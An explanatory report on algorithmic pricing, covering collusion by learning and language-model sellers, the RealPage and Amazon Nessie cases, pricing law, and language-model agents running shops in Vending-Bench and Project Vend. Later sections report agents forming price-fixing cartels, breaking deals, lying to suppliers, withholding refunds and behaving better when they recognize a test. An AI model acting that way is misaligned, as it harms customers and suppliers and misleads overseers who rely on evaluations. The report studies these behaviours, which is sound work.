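Language models don't need the long training because they already contain general knowledge of how markets work. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two sellers run by OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same simulated market for 300 periods. In each period, a seller's model received its costs, a price limit, up to 100 periods of market history, and the notes it had written in the previous period. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was also a program. The sellers could communicate only through their prices.

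The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. Both told the model to maximize the user's long-run profit and to explore different pricing strategies. The first version then repeated the profit goal and warned against actions that undermine profitability, while the second pointed out that a price below the competitor's typically sells more. Both produced prices above the competitive level of 1.47. The second led to an average price of 1.69, and the first led to higher prices and profits close to those of a monopolist. A merchant choosing between these wordings would have little reason to expect one of them to lead to higher prices for customers.

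To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced the model's planning notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting the rival lowered it by 0.038. The replacement also deleted the model's other notes, which may have affected the size of these changes. But the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions, which shows that the content of the plan matters.

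The language-model sellers also responded to each other's prices in a way consistent with punishment, but the response was weak. With the first instructions, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, a seller's price in the next period was about 0.01 lower. The Q-learning sellers, by comparison, cut their price from 1.78 to about 1.54 after the forced deviation. Language models may therefore keep prices high mostly because they are reluctant to start a price war, and much less because they have experienced one.

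Telling the model that early profit is better than late profit made no difference to the average price, which was 1.685, though its notes mentioned price wars more often. When the two sellers had different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the undercutting hint earned more. A merchant who noticed this would have a reason to switch to the instructions with that hint.

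Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the first instructions. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit was 27.19, which is 43% of the way from the competitive profit (22.29) to the monopoly profit (33.75). GPT-5.2 colluded much less than GPT-4, which earned near-monopoly profits under the same instructions, but it still did not price competitively.

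### Mixed and larger groups of sellers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how differences between sellers affect collusion. Its experiments used a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, with ten runs of up to 1,000 periods for each condition. Two identical sellers that valued future profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% if one of them cared only about the current period, and to 7% if one could not see its rival's past prices. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, the markup was 2% if the program was frozen and 8% if it kept learning, and the two never settled on a common price. Pairing a large model with a smaller one reduced the markup only to 21%, because the smaller model followed the larger one.

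The results for more than two sellers depend on the benchmark. Keppo and colleagues measured all prices against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises. The last column of the table gives the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula assuming that the other market settings stayed the same.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Above the competitive price for that number |
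|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers charged the full monopoly price for a market of that size. With five sellers, prices had not settled by the end, and the five-seller figure is the average of the lowest price in the last period. Keppo and colleagues conclude that five sellers fail to sustain collusion, but customers would still have paid about 15% more than in a competitive market.

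Sellers can also collude without keeping the price of every product high. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much of several products to supply. Without communicating, they divided the market by specializing in different products.

### Why tests of a single seller miss the problem

Each program in these experiments works as intended and raises its owner's profit, without the owner asking for collusion, but customers are worse off. If both sellers raise their price from 1.47 to 1.78, together they gain about 0.20 per period. Customers lose about 0.27 in *consumer surplus*, the difference between what their purchases are worth to them and what they pay. They lose more than the sellers gain because total sales also fall by 12%, and nobody benefits from the sales that no longer happen.

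This is an unusual safety problem because the harm comes from the combination of programs. A company that tests its own program alone will see nothing wrong. When Fish and colleagues ran GPT-4 as the only seller in a market, it earned 99% of the best possible profit in 96% of periods after the first 100. Most companies would consider that a good result and deploy the program.

Testing a program against scripted rivals can be just as misleading. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran their trained programs against nine scripted strategies, including one that always charges the competitive price and one that always charges the monopoly price. The average price index was 0.155, compared with 0.67 when the same programs faced their training partners. An inspector using only the scripted rivals would have concluded that these programs price almost competitively.

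Asking the program doesn't help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it said it would not. Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal more, but Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers and found that this is not a sufficient safeguard on its own. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intentions accurately, but its stated reasoning did not match how it arrived at its prices. The model whose stated reasoning matched best still charged more than the competitive price.

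A useful test has to run the pricing programs against the competing programs they will meet in the market and compare the resulting prices with the competitive price. In a simulation, the tester can calculate the competitive price from the demand formula, but in a real market they would have to estimate costs and demand, and competitors are unlikely to share their software. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand the programs and test them in a replica of the industry, something they cannot do with human managers. But the law generally allows sellers to keep prices high if they have not communicated, so finding that programs do this would not necessarily give an authority the power to stop it.

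Some remedies change the market instead of the programs. Keppo and colleagues suggest restricting how competitors share data and encouraging them to use different algorithms, because collusion weakened in their experiments when sellers had different data or different algorithms. Replacing or retraining one seller's program would also break up the coordination that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso observed, at least until the two programs learned to coordinate again.

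## Pricing software in real markets and in law

Economists studying real prices rarely know which sellers use pricing software, what it computes or what the competitive price would be. Germany's petrol market is easier to study because stations must report every price change to a national database. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used such records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to examine what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

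### Margins at German petrol stations

The researchers had no list of stations that bought the software, so they inferred adoption from prices. They measured how often a station changed its price each day, how large the changes were, and how fast it responded to a rival, and tested each measure for a *structural break*, a date when its average shifts abruptly. For example, a station might change its price four times a day for two years and nine times a day after that. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the three measures broke at about the same time. Most breaks fell around the time the software spread, which supports the method, although a new manager could also have caused some of them.

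Stations also choose whether to adopt the software. If a station adopts it because a nearby rival has just closed, its margin will rise for both reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted, since a chain's headquarters doesn't decide on software because of one local closure. This works only if brands didn't make other changes that affected margins when they adopted the software.

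Stations with no competitor nearby gained nothing from adopting the software. Where there were two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. In an August 2020 version of the study, margins rose by an estimated 28% where there were two stations and both adopted, but the rise began only about a year after both had done so. On a margin of 8 cents a liter, a 28% rise adds about 2.2 cents, or €1.12 for a 50-liter tank.

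If the software simply worked out what each station's customers would pay, lone stations should have gained too. They didn't, so the gain at other stations probably came from weaker competition. The delay suggests that the programs were learning, but they can't have learned the way the simulated Q-learning sellers did. Even hourly price changes would give only 8,760 periods in a year, about a hundredth of what those sellers typically needed.

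Other explanations also fit the data. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, discuss the possibility that a software supplier coordinates the stations that use its product. A simple rule that matches a rival's price within minutes could also produce these prices, because a station gains little by undercutting a rival that reacts so fast. Price records don't show which program a station ran or whether the program learned at all, so they can't distinguish these cases. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that information about companies' pricing technology is rarely available. Lawsuits are one of the few ways it becomes public.

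### RealPage's rent recommendations

In August 2024 the US government sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes three prediction models in RealPage's AI Revenue Management product. One estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment at a given property. The other two estimate how likely a current tenant is to renew, before and after the landlord has approved a new rent. The software combines these predictions with other inputs to estimate supply and demand at the property, and then recommends a rent. As described, it doesn't try out rents to learn which earn most, so it isn't reinforcement learning.

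The government objected mainly to the software's use of competing landlords' private records, such as signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. A landlord with ten empty apartments normally can't tell whether the building across the street is full or half empty, so cutting the rent first is the safe choice. A program with access to the other building's records can recommend waiting.

The government also objected to "guardrails", rules that override the models in ways that tend to push rents up. Suppose the models recommend \$1,900 and \$2,000 in alternate weeks, and a guardrail allows any increase but limits decreases to 1% a week. The rent then alternates between \$2,000 and \$1,980, averaging \$1,990, which is \$40 above the average recommendation.

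In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a settlement with these main terms:

- The software can't use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage can train models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease still in force.
- The current models can't use location at a finer level than the state, and future models trained on private data can't go below the national level.
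- Limits on rent increases and decreases must be symmetrical, and each landlord must set its own.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's antitrust settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement ends only the federal government's case. Several states were still pursuing their own claims, and they asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the settlement had made those claims moot (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

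Renters sued separately in Tennessee. The official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists a fund of \$359,925,000 for people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software at any time from October 18, 2018, through November 21, 2025. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that an October 15 filing shows the court approved the settlements.

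RealPage denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) was a consent agreement reached "without trial or adjudication of any issue of fact or law", and the renters' case also ended in settlement, so no court has ruled in either case on whether the software raised rents.

### Amazon's Project Nessie

Project Nessie was a pricing program that Amazon used for goods it sells itself. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that in the early 2010s Amazon began testing whether other stores' pricing programs copied its prices, and found that many did. Nessie then predicted, for each product, how likely the store with the lowest price was to follow an increase. If the likelihood was high enough, Amazon raised its price and kept it there once the other store followed.

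The FTC says that Amazon accepted the risk of raising a price as long as rivals followed at least 20% of the time. Suppose Amazon sells 100 units of a product a week at a profit of \$6 each and raises the price by \$1. If the rival follows, Amazon sells 95 units a week at a profit of \$7 each and gains \$65 a week, or \$650 over ten weeks. If the rival doesn't follow, Amazon sells 70 units that week, loses \$110 and goes back to the old price. At a 20% chance, the average gain is $0.2\times650-0.8\times110=\$42$ per attempt. The average is positive even though most attempts fail, because a successful increase lasts ten weeks and a failed one lasts only one.

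According to the complaint, Amazon calculated that Nessie added over \$1 billion to its profit from 2016 to 2018. In April 2018, Nessie set the prices of more than 8 million items that customers bought for almost \$194 million. Amazon allegedly switched it off during the holiday season and its Prime Day sale, when more people were watching, and paused it in 2019.

The FTC's complaint against Amazon describes experiments, a prediction and a rule for acting on it. This resembles the one-step systems many retailers use, and nothing in the description shows that a program learned a policy from its rewards. The FTC also describes a simpler Amazon rule that immediately matches the lowest price but never undercuts it. This rule needs no learning either, yet a rival that cuts its price gains few customers from Amazon, much as if Amazon were punishing the cut.

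Amazon disputes this account. Its spokesman told Insurance Journal (2023) that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices down to unsustainable levels, and that the company had stopped using it years earlier. Matching can do this. If a shop lists a \$20 toaster for \$12 by mistake, Amazon may copy the price, and a third shop may copy Amazon. After the first shop corrects its mistake, Amazon and the third shop can keep matching each other at \$12 until one of them raises its price. But the FTC says that Nessie raised prices on products that Amazon was already selling at a profit, which doesn't fit Amazon's explanation well.

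The case is due for trial in Seattle on March 29, 2027, before a judge without a jury. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides argued in the fall of 2026 over whether to keep that date. It still stood on November 30, according to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026). The trial will cover Amazon's wider rules for sellers as well as Nessie.

### Different prices for the same groceries

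In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive policy group, published a test of prices on Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. More than 400 volunteers looked up the same products from the same stores at the same time. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest price was up to 23% above the lowest.

Instacart said that retailers were running short, random price tests and that the prices did not depend on shoppers' personal data. These are the same kind of experiment as the randomized tests in earlier sections. Alibaba's researchers avoided such tests on Tmall because they considered them illegal. Of the three systems, this one comes closest to trial and error, because it charges different prices to see what people buy. It is not publicly clear whether a program or the retailers' staff acted on the results.

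That month, Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an inquiry into Instacart's pricing tool. A few days later, Instacart ended the tests. Its \$60 million settlement with the FTC at about the same time concerned other matters, such as its advertising of free delivery.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

The main US law against price fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It covers pricing software when sellers use the software to carry out an agreement. In Britain, the competition authority fined an online poster seller in 2016 for agreeing with a rival not to undercut each other's prices and setting its software to follow the agreement. In the RealPage case, the US government could cite the landlords' contracts with RealPage and the data they shared through it.

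The law generally allows sellers to keep prices high by watching each other, as long as they make no agreement. One practical reason is that a court could hardly order a petrol station to ignore the price displayed across the road. Using the same pricing software isn't enough by itself to break the law either. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed pricing software from the same company. The plaintiffs did not allege that the hotels had agreed with each other to use it.

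The FTC challenges Nessie under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and reaches further than the Sherman Act. It doesn't allege an agreement, and Amazon replied that parallel pricing without one is lawful. In his *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024), Judge John Chun used a test from a 1984 appeals court ruling, under which parallel pricing without an agreement can be unfair only if there is at least some sign of oppressiveness, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent legitimate reason. He let the claim go ahead because the FTC's allegations, if true, were enough to show an anticompetitive purpose.

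The test works against Nessie because people at Amazon allegedly knew that rivals would follow and designed the program around it. It would be much harder to apply to two programs that learn separately to keep prices high. Each owner would have set its program to maximize profit, which is a legitimate aim, and might never have known how the program did it. Any plan would be spread over thousands of learned values rather than written in the companies' emails.

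### New rules in California, New York and Europe

California amended its main competition law in October 2025, effective January 1, 2026. The amendment, Assembly Bill 325, defines a *common pricing algorithm* as a method used by two or more persons that "uses competitor data to recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence a price". It prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy or while coercing someone to adopt the recommended price. The coercion rule doesn't require an agreement between competitors. At the start of a case, plaintiffs no longer have to rule out the possibility that the sellers acted independently.

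These changes make a case like the one against RealPage easier to bring. They do little about two sellers whose separately developed programs learn to avoid undercutting each other, since those sellers share no algorithm and coerce nobody. If both sellers had bought the same program, that program could meet the definition, but a plaintiff would still need to show a conspiracy or coercion.

New York passed a law in October 2025 against software that coordinates rents among landlords. The state also requires businesses to display a notice when they use a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". This rule has applied since November 10, 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a challenge by the National Retail Federation. The penalty is up to \$1,000 per violation.

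The notice tells customers that their data affected the price but not whether they are paying more than others. It would appear when a loyal customer gets a personal discount, but not in a random test like the one Instacart described, because such a test uses no personal data. A shopper in that kind of test could pay 23% more than a neighbor without seeing a notice.

Since May 2022, the European Union has required sellers to tell consumers when a price is personalized through automated decision-making. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the company that uses it, so a company can't escape liability by blaming its software. The guidelines don't widen what counts as collusion, because EU law still requires an agreement or some other form of coordination and lets companies adapt on their own to what rivals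 do.

### What the software can do for customers

The case for pricing software is strongest where prices would otherwise be slow to change. A shop with ten yogurts that expire tonight might sell six at \$2.00 and throw four away, earning \$12.00. If it could sell all ten at \$1.30, it would earn \$13.00, customers would pay less and nothing would go to waste. Changing thousands of price labels by hand every evening isn't practical, so most shops leave the price alone. Robert Sanders (2024), in *Dynamic Pricing and Organic Waste Bans*, estimated from a grocery chain's data that adjusting prices like this would cut food waste by 21% and raise the chain's margins by 3%. The estimates come from a model of how shoppers and stores would behave, and the chain did not test them in its stores.

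Pricing software can also lower prices faster when the market falls. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, compares American apartment buildings with and without rent-setting software from 2005 to 2019. Buildings with the software raised rents more in booms but cut them more in busts, which keeps more apartments occupied when demand is weak. Rents were also higher where more buildings used the software, including in buildings that did not use it.

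## Language-model agents that run a shop

Almost every program in the earlier sections made one kind of decision, such as an order, a bid or a price, and its developers trained it on that decision. Since 2025 a few companies have instead given a general language model written instructions to run a business. Such a model is trained on large amounts of text and partly by reinforcement learning on other tasks. A surrounding program calls the model repeatedly. Each time, the model uses a tool, for example to send an email or change a price, and receives the result. Researchers call such a system a language-model *agent*.

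A language-model agent's weights stay fixed while it runs the shop, so anything it learns about its customers has to fit into the recent text it can read or the notes it writes. It also has to work out the shop's current state for itself. A base-stock rule includes stock on order in its formula, but the agent has to work out that number from its emails and can forget a delivery.

### A simulated vending machine

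Backlund and Petersson (2025) built *Vending-Bench*, a simulated business, to test how long language-model agents keep working sensibly. They founded Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI models by having them run businesses. The agent starts with \$500 and pays \$2 a day for a vending machine with twelve slots. It can search the web, email wholesalers, check its stock and money, and keep notes. A second agent fills the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices on the first agent's instructions.

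Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about their products. A formula calculates how much customers buy, using each product's reference price, base level of sales and *elasticity*, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a can of soda has a reference price of \$2.00, base sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −2. At \$2.20, 10% above the reference, sales fall by 20% to 8 cans. If each can costs \$1.00, the daily profit drops from \$10.00 to \$9.60. The formula then adjusts sales for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety of products on offer.

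A run lasted up to 2,000 messages. The score was the agent's net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at its purchase price. Each model had five runs, and one person who had never seen the task played once, for five hours. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged \$2,218, and the person scored \$844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at \$476 with no sales, and only three of its five runs increased its net worth.

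Many of the failures began when an agent tried to restock before its order had arrived. The agent received an email with the expected delivery day and told the second agent to restock on the morning of that day, but the goods sometimes came later in the day. Checking again the next morning would have solved the problem. Instead, one Sonnet agent declared the business closed and, when its account kept being charged the \$2 fee, emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, gave a supplier one second to pay \$30,926.50 for products that had in fact arrived. An agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini began describing its actions instead of using its tools, and did nothing for about 1,300 messages.

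On average, every model stopped selling before its runs ended. Full memory doesn't explain this well, since Sonnet stopped selling about 51 days after its memory filled up and GPT-4o mini did worse when the researchers gave it a larger memory. Removing the daily fee did not increase GPT-4o mini's sales, because it tended to wait for the next day instead of trading.

### Later versions and scores

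The original scoring favored agents that piled up stock. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini finished with more than the initial \$500 in cash. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* therefore uses a simpler measure, the bank balance after one simulated year. It also makes business harder. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing to a deal, deliveries arrive late, trusted wholesalers close, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

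When this version came out, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with \$5,478, Sherwood News reported. The table shows selected scores from the fall of 2026. The two newest, for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, come from a November 15 news item in Chinese by 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

| Model | Average balance after one year | Multiple of the starting \$500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | \$16,484 | 33 |
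| GPT-6 Astra | \$15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | \$14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | \$11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | \$10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | \$9,628 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | \$9,235 | 18 |

The best models no longer stop acting halfway through the year. According to Andon Labs, they use their tools at a steady rate throughout and get good purchase prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. Their results also vary much less, with GPT-6 Astra's margin of error at \$1,074, or about 7% of its average.

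According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about \$63,000 in the year, about four times what the leading model earns. The balance leaves out the cost of running the model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the fees for a simulated year at \$810 for GPT-6 Astra and \$104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees shrinks Astra's lead over Sol from \$1,087 to \$381, which is well within the margin of error.

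### The shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack.

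The shop lost money. One customer offered \$100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs \$15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. It then announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. The steepest loss came from tungsten cubes, which became popular after a customer requested one as a joke. The agent quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and sold them for less than it had paid.

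On March 31 the agent reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), went much better. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent, which now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, could always see what it had paid for each item and could collect payment before ordering. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was a procedure that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Prices rose and delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic.

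Adding a manager probably didn't help. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Extra refunds can easily cancel the savings from fewer discounts. On \$20 items, ten discounts of 25% cost \$50, and so do two such discounts plus two full refunds. Both agents ran on the same model, so the manager was prone to the same mistakes as the agent it supervised. A separate agent for T-shirts and other merchandise did better, which Anthropic attributes partly to a clear division of work.

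Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures over the same months, so its figures can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals by the end, so some of the improvement may have come from easier customers.

### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation and the real shops pose noticeably different problems:

| | Vending-Bench 2 | Real shops |
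|---|---|---|
| Customers | A formula decides what sells, and some customers email for refunds | People bargain, invent stories and propose contracts |
| Suppliers | Simulated wholesalers, some of them dishonest | Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler in Project Vend's first phase, and a person checked purchases in the second |
| Physical work | Tools move the stock on command | People restock the shelves |
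| Authority | One agent makes every decision | Staff, a manager agent and the shop's agent can all appear to be in charge |

The biggest difference was that customers misled the agent. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash suggested 400 pounds at \$0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference between that and the market price. At a January price of \$0.80, the shop would have owed \$60. American law has banned onion futures since 1958, and the agents dropped the plan only after another employee told them about the ban.

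Claudius also made mistakes about who had authority. After an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that employee as a security officer at \$10 an hour, although it had no power to employ people and the wage was below California's minimum. During a vote on the manager agent's name, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a colleague called Mihir had won. Claudius then announced Mihir as the actual chief executive, and Anthropic's staff had to step in.

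*Wall Street Journal* reporters put the agents under more pressure than Anthropic's own employees had when Anthropic let them test the setups from both phases in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the trial started with \$1,000 and ended in financial ruin. The journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

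Andon Labs has since opened shops to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, traces the move from one office machine to stores and cafés within about a year. In Stockholm, the company gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers the first two weeks, which seemed to go well. This doesn't show that the café was profitable, because rent and wages may have exceeded what it earned on coffee.

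A reporter from the local news site SFGate visited the company's AI-run store in San Francisco and found no customers, nothing useful to buy and a business losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One visit is weak evidence about a year's sales, but it points to an assumption in the simulation, where a formula supplies the vending machine with customers every day. A new store has to attract them.

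Finding customers seems to be hard for the newest agents too. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent their own businesses and run them in the real world. In early December 2026 the page listed 15 businesses, including a translation service and a printer of funeral programs. All were losing money, and together they had made 12 sales and lost \$2,742. They may not have been operating for long, and starting a company is harder than stocking a vending machine. Still, a model's score of \$15,000 in Vending-Bench 2 is poor evidence that it could earn anything like that in a real shop.

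### Cartels, false quotes and unpaid refunds

In Vending-Bench 2, the agent is told that only its bank balance counts. In a competitive version, the *Arena*, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Anthropic describes one such test in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the published report on how it tested the model. The prompt included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to Andon Labs's notes on the card.

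Fish and colleagues' simulated sellers could communicate only through their prices. The Arena's agents can explicitly agree on prices, which American law clearly prohibits real sellers from doing. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs then ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. It is uncertain which of the two is more prone to collude, because a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten if they were equally prone.

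In its written reasoning, Fable 5 described price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

Price-fixing agreements between agents can break down. In a contest on a simulated San Francisco street, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke one, according to the Japanese site TechFeed's summary of a TechCrunch report. Opus 5 abandoned its deal with Kimi K3 but didn't mention this for a week, during which both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also became a wholesaler and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

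Suppliers were the other main target. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could read, or if its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. Claude Opus 5.5 paid \$1.35 for a soda, then told a competing supplier it was paying \$1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price. At 20 sodas a day, saving 35 cents each would add up to \$2,555 over the year, more than a quarter of that model's average balance. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes.

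The agents withheld refunds from customers. TechFeed reports that Andon Labs had earlier caught Claude Opus 4.6 promising refunds that it did not pay. Opus 5 made no such promises but ignored complaints that deserved a refund, and Grok 4.7 refused most requests.

Scoring an agent by its bank balance rewards misconduct such as cheating a supplier, unless the simulation includes some consequence for it. Similarly, an inventory program doesn't account for customers' annoyance unless its reward includes a penalty for missed sales. Andon Labs suspects that the models' training also rewarded misconduct. Anthropic has suggested that reinforcement learning could eventually teach models to make sound business decisions, but a reward based on profit alone could encourage the same misconduct.

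High scores don't require cheating. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it made more money in the September comparison than any model that lied. Conduct can also change quickly between versions. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

Developers' own tests can give different results. When Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 25, 2026, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Andon Labs reported the broken agreements five days later. Both findings can be true, since a model may be honest in most situations but dishonest in a year-long contest over money.

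### Agents that recognize the test

Some models' reasoning shows that they identified the shop as a simulation. Fable 5 gave this as a reason to withhold a customer's money. If that was the cause, the simulation overstates how badly the model would treat real people.

Recognizing a benchmark can also make a model more cautious. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the original Vending-Bench paper, including the reference price and elasticity for every product. According to 新智元, it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and complaints as tests. It was partly right, because Andon Labs' public description of the benchmark mentions both. The model placed only small orders, which don't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs says this caution explains part, but not all, of the low score, so the score may understate what the model could earn in a shop it took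 to be real.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured such an effect directly in a small experiment. In a programming task with a tempting shortcut, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. After the researcher added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, it cheated in 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used only one task and a very obvious hint, but it shows that good conduct in a recognizable test may not carry over to a shop.

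Developers know that a model's awareness of being tested can affect its choices, but they have not measured how much. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little information about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

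TechFeed reports that Petersson, responding to the idea that misconduct in a simulation is harmless, said nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from real business. The distinction can be hard to draw, as in Project Vend, where the customers and products were real but the email tool could not send real emails and Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler. An agent that mistook such a shop for a simulation could treat its real customers as part of a game.

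### A narrower role in retail

Researchers have since built many more simulated shops. *AutoVend* (2026) lists benchmarks for a supermarket, for single online stores and for several online stores that share a warehouse, and adds one with vending machines at many sites. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced that it was opening up the platform behind its own shops.

The retailers that published field results in 2026 gave their software much less freedom. Alibaba's network outputs order targets and Zalando's system recommends discounts, so neither can promise a refund or act on a customer's invented story. Of the deployed systems in the earlier sections, Kuaishou's advertising system is the most similar to a shop agent. A language model sets hourly limits, and other programs place bids within them.

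A shop could divide the work in the same way. The language model would read suppliers' emails and answer customers, a stock formula would calculate the orders, and a fixed rule would block any sale below cost. Project Vend moved partly in this direction when Anthropic showed the agent its purchase costs and made it follow a checklist. A retailer would still need to know whether the agent does better than its current staff and software. Anthropic's reports don't show this, because they don't include a comparable shop with a human manager.
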